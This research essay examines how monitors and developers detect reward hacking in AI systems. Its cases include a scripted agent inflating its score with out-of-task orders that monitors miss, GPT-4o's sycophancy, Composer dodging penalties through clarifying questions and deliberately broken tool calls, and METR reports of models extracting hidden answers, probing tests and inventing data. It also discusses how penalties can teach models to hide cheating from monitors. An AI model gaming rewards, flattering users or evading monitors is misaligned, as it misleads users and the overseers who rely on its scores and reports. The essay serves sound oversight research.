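A wrong answer with a high score may be an exploit or an honest failure. Kezendirane tested whether monitors could tell the two apart in a simulated office task, in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. This score can exceed the agent's real progress either because the agent manipulated the list or because it made mistakes.

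Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 attempts to manipulate the score and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. Its AUROC was 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 93%. A monitor using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 4 attempts with one prompt. It caught 13 with another prompt but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. A simple program that checked for the two known kinds of manipulation caught all 14 attempts and flagged 1 honest failure.

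### Exploits that the instructions do not name

Kezendirane also tested an exploit that none of the prompts mentioned. An agent that has completed two of its four orders should score 50%. If it adds two orders from outside the task and completes them, its score rises to four out of six, or 67%.

Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Across the different prompts and inputs, 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders, but Gemini failed to connect them with the higher score.

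With the agent's full log, the Llama monitor flagged all 25 exploit episodes and none of 25 honest failures, but all its explanations wrongly stated that the agent had removed orders from the list. It seems to have reacted to an unusual change without correctly identifying it, much as a novelty detector would. With extra notes on what each action had changed, it also flagged 15 of the honest failures. The program that had caught every known exploit caught none of the 25 exploit episodes.

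The experiment is small. All the episodes came from one scripted agent in one environment, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning. But it shows that a model can notice what happened, have a definition that covers it, and still not recognize the exploit.

Leaving a source out of training, as in *RH-Detect*, does not usually test for new kinds of exploit, because other sources contain similar ones. Countdown-Code is an exception because it supplied all the examples of reward tampering, in which a model rewrites the code that checks its answer. The detector scored 99.9% without training on any of these examples. However, the model had already scored 96.9% before training as a detector, and reward tampering is a well-known idea that probably appears in language models' pretraining data.

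A labelled set cannot contain an exploit that nobody has recognized. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding problems, reports that judge models were highly effective at finding exploits. The researchers manually reviewed the solutions that a judge or an automated test had flagged, and assumed the rest were honest because there were too many to check. An exploit that every detector missed would therefore not have counted as a miss.

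*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a method that depends less on known examples. The method cuts off a model's reasoning at different points, forces an answer, and measures how much reward the model obtains. A shortcut may earn the reward with little reasoning, whereas an honest solution usually needs more. The paper reports that grouping answers by this measure revealed loopholes the researchers had not specified in advance. Because the method looks for unusually low effort, it might miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as an honest answer.

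## What reports from deployed systems add

Developers sometimes publish accounts of faults they found only after releasing a model. Unlike most experiments, these accounts cover exploits that got past the developer's usual checks and reached users. People noticed the subtle exploits through complaints, a vague sense that something had changed, or counts over many answers. None of the developers mentions using a novelty detector.

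### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

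One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and the users' votes score it 2 points above. If the votes get 30% of the weight in the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower than the plain one. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, although neither signal has changed.

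OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the bias towards agreement that researchers have measured in reward models. But neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so user votes are a plausible but unproven cause.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one, and the users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in its A/B test measures, so this test relied partly on the same feedback as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please voters would therefore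 do well on it.

The expert testers, who talk to each model at length before release, came closer to finding the fault. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI says this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, instead reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called the new version sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If so, staff had already identified the fault, and a better detector might have made no difference.

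OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman's admission that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

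Signs of trouble appeared before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

### Whether a novelty detector would have raised a flag

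The table's entries are inferences, since neither account reports such a test. They apply to a detector that scores one answer at a time and uses the previous version's answers as reference data.

| Stage | Likely result (inferred) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the new reward | Few flags | The earlier version already praised and agreed with users |
| Offline evaluations | Few flags | Math and coding prompts leave little room for flattery |
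| A/B test | Few flags, and little reason to act on them | Users seemed to prefer the new answers |
| Expert testing | Perhaps slightly more flags than usual | Testers sensed a change in tone, but no single answer need look strange |
| First days after release | Flags on some extreme answers | The earlier version might almost never have written them |

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one of the extreme answers, which Bloomberg had reported. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. A detector that scored only the reply might have accepted it as ordinary motivational text. A detector that also used the prompt could have flagged it if the earlier version nearly always responded to such requests with concern. Some of the most harmful answers may therefore have been easier to detect than everyday flattery.

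Flags from a novelty detector might not have prevented the release either. The testers' feeling that the model was slightly off was much like such a flag, because it indicated a change without establishing that the change was bad. OpenAI had this warning and released the update anyway because users had responded well. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It is also adding evaluations for sycophancy, which test for a known fault rather than novelty.

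### A verbal habit traced to a reward

A second OpenAI account, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes a much less harmful fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check, and they found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

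The numbers of goblin mentions did not seem alarming until a larger increase with GPT-5.4. Staff then found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

They next compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with the creature words. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

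This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but it does not show that the word itself earned the extra score. Answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A cleaner test would change only the creature word and compare the scores.

People noticed both faults before any automated check detected them. OpenAI acted on the flattery within days, but it didn't find the source of the goblins until months after first counting them, when it had already started training GPT-5.5. There was little urgency to find it, because one goblin in an answer is harmless.

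Once someone had identified the word, it was easy to count its uses across many answers, which could reveal a shift that no single answer would. Counting any one word would not reveal a shift toward flattery.

The habit also spread to data that a detector might use as its reference. OpenAI reuses some model-written answers for fine-tuning, and it found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. A novelty detector fitted to that data, or to the fine-tuned model's answers, could learn to treat these words as ordinary. The investigators later found that the model also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

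### Questions in place of edits

Another company's case involves an exploit that can look like good behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to users' code. It received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often appropriate, so a detector would have had little reason to flag an individual question. The developers noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward to stabilize that rate.

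Another of Composer's exploits was easier to recognize. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploits are less likely to succeed when real users provide the reward, because people trying to get work done have little tolerance for failures. They acknowledge that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Users can see when Composer has not written the code they asked for, but the people who liked the new GPT-4o had no such obvious sign that its praise was undeserved.

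### Cheating that leaves a record

Exploits that involve tools can be easier to identify because they leave a record of what the model did. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

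The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. If cheating counted as failure, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counted as success, the horizon was over 270 hours. If attempts with cheating were discarded, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

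It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure for finding such cases. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review all the flagged runs. A reviewer who finds a command that extracts the answer has strong evidence of cheating without solving the task. The false "99" in the medical-test answer leaves no comparable evidence, so the reviewer has to do the calculation to find the error.

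An unusual score can also reveal an exploit. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers looked for abnormally high scores from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. This is a form of novelty detection that uses the score instead of the text. It did not work on another set of tasks, HCAST, where scores could not exceed 1 and a successful cheat could get the same score as a legitimate success, so the researchers had a language model read the outputs. A check on scores could also miss a fluent wrong answer if its reward is no higher than a good answer's.

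Both methods raised many false alarms, and each missed some exploits. On a set of runs by an older Claude model, the score check found three real cases and the language model found four, with two in common. If the methods work independently, a standard estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. But subtle exploits may be hard for both methods to detect, and the true total would then be higher.

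The record is less useful if the model hides what it is doing. METR found that o3 usually described its cheating openly, but warned that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches could teach models to cheat in ways the monitor misses. For this reason, METR says it might worry more if later models showed far fewer visible faults. Fewer visible faults could also mean that training had worked, and METR says that distinguishing between these explanations would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

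### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

The GPT-4o and Composer cases show that subtle exploits reach users, but not how often. The public learns of an exploit only if someone notices it, traces it and decides to publish. Suppose developers publish one in five of the subtle exploits they notice, and ten accounts appear. The total number of subtle exploits would be about 100 if developers notice half of them, but about 1,000 if they notice only 5%.

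In 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of concerning behaviour during training or evaluation. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın hatalarını gizlediği ve veri uydurduğu 6 vaka tespit edildi*, a Turkish newspaper report, says the company described them as individual examples that do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* reports that in one case GPT-5.6 Sol instructed itself during training to invent missing data. The instruction was clear evidence of misconduct, but the invented data alone might have looked normal.

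Estimating a rate requires a sample of ordinary use that includes conversations nobody complained about. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes one attempt, in which OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol respond to real coding tasks from its employees. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This figure includes unauthorized actions as well as invented results, so it is not a rate of subtle exploits.

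Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier flagged 9% of these conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its criteria included whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise matched the merit of an idea.

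Even a rate from a representative sample depends on the classifier's errors:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

If a classifier flags 9% of conversations, catches 80% of sycophantic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true share of sycophantic conversations is about 5%. If it catches half and wrongly flags 1%, the true share is about 16%. To measure these error rates, someone has to identify the sycophantic conversations independently, and people may miss the subtlest ones too.
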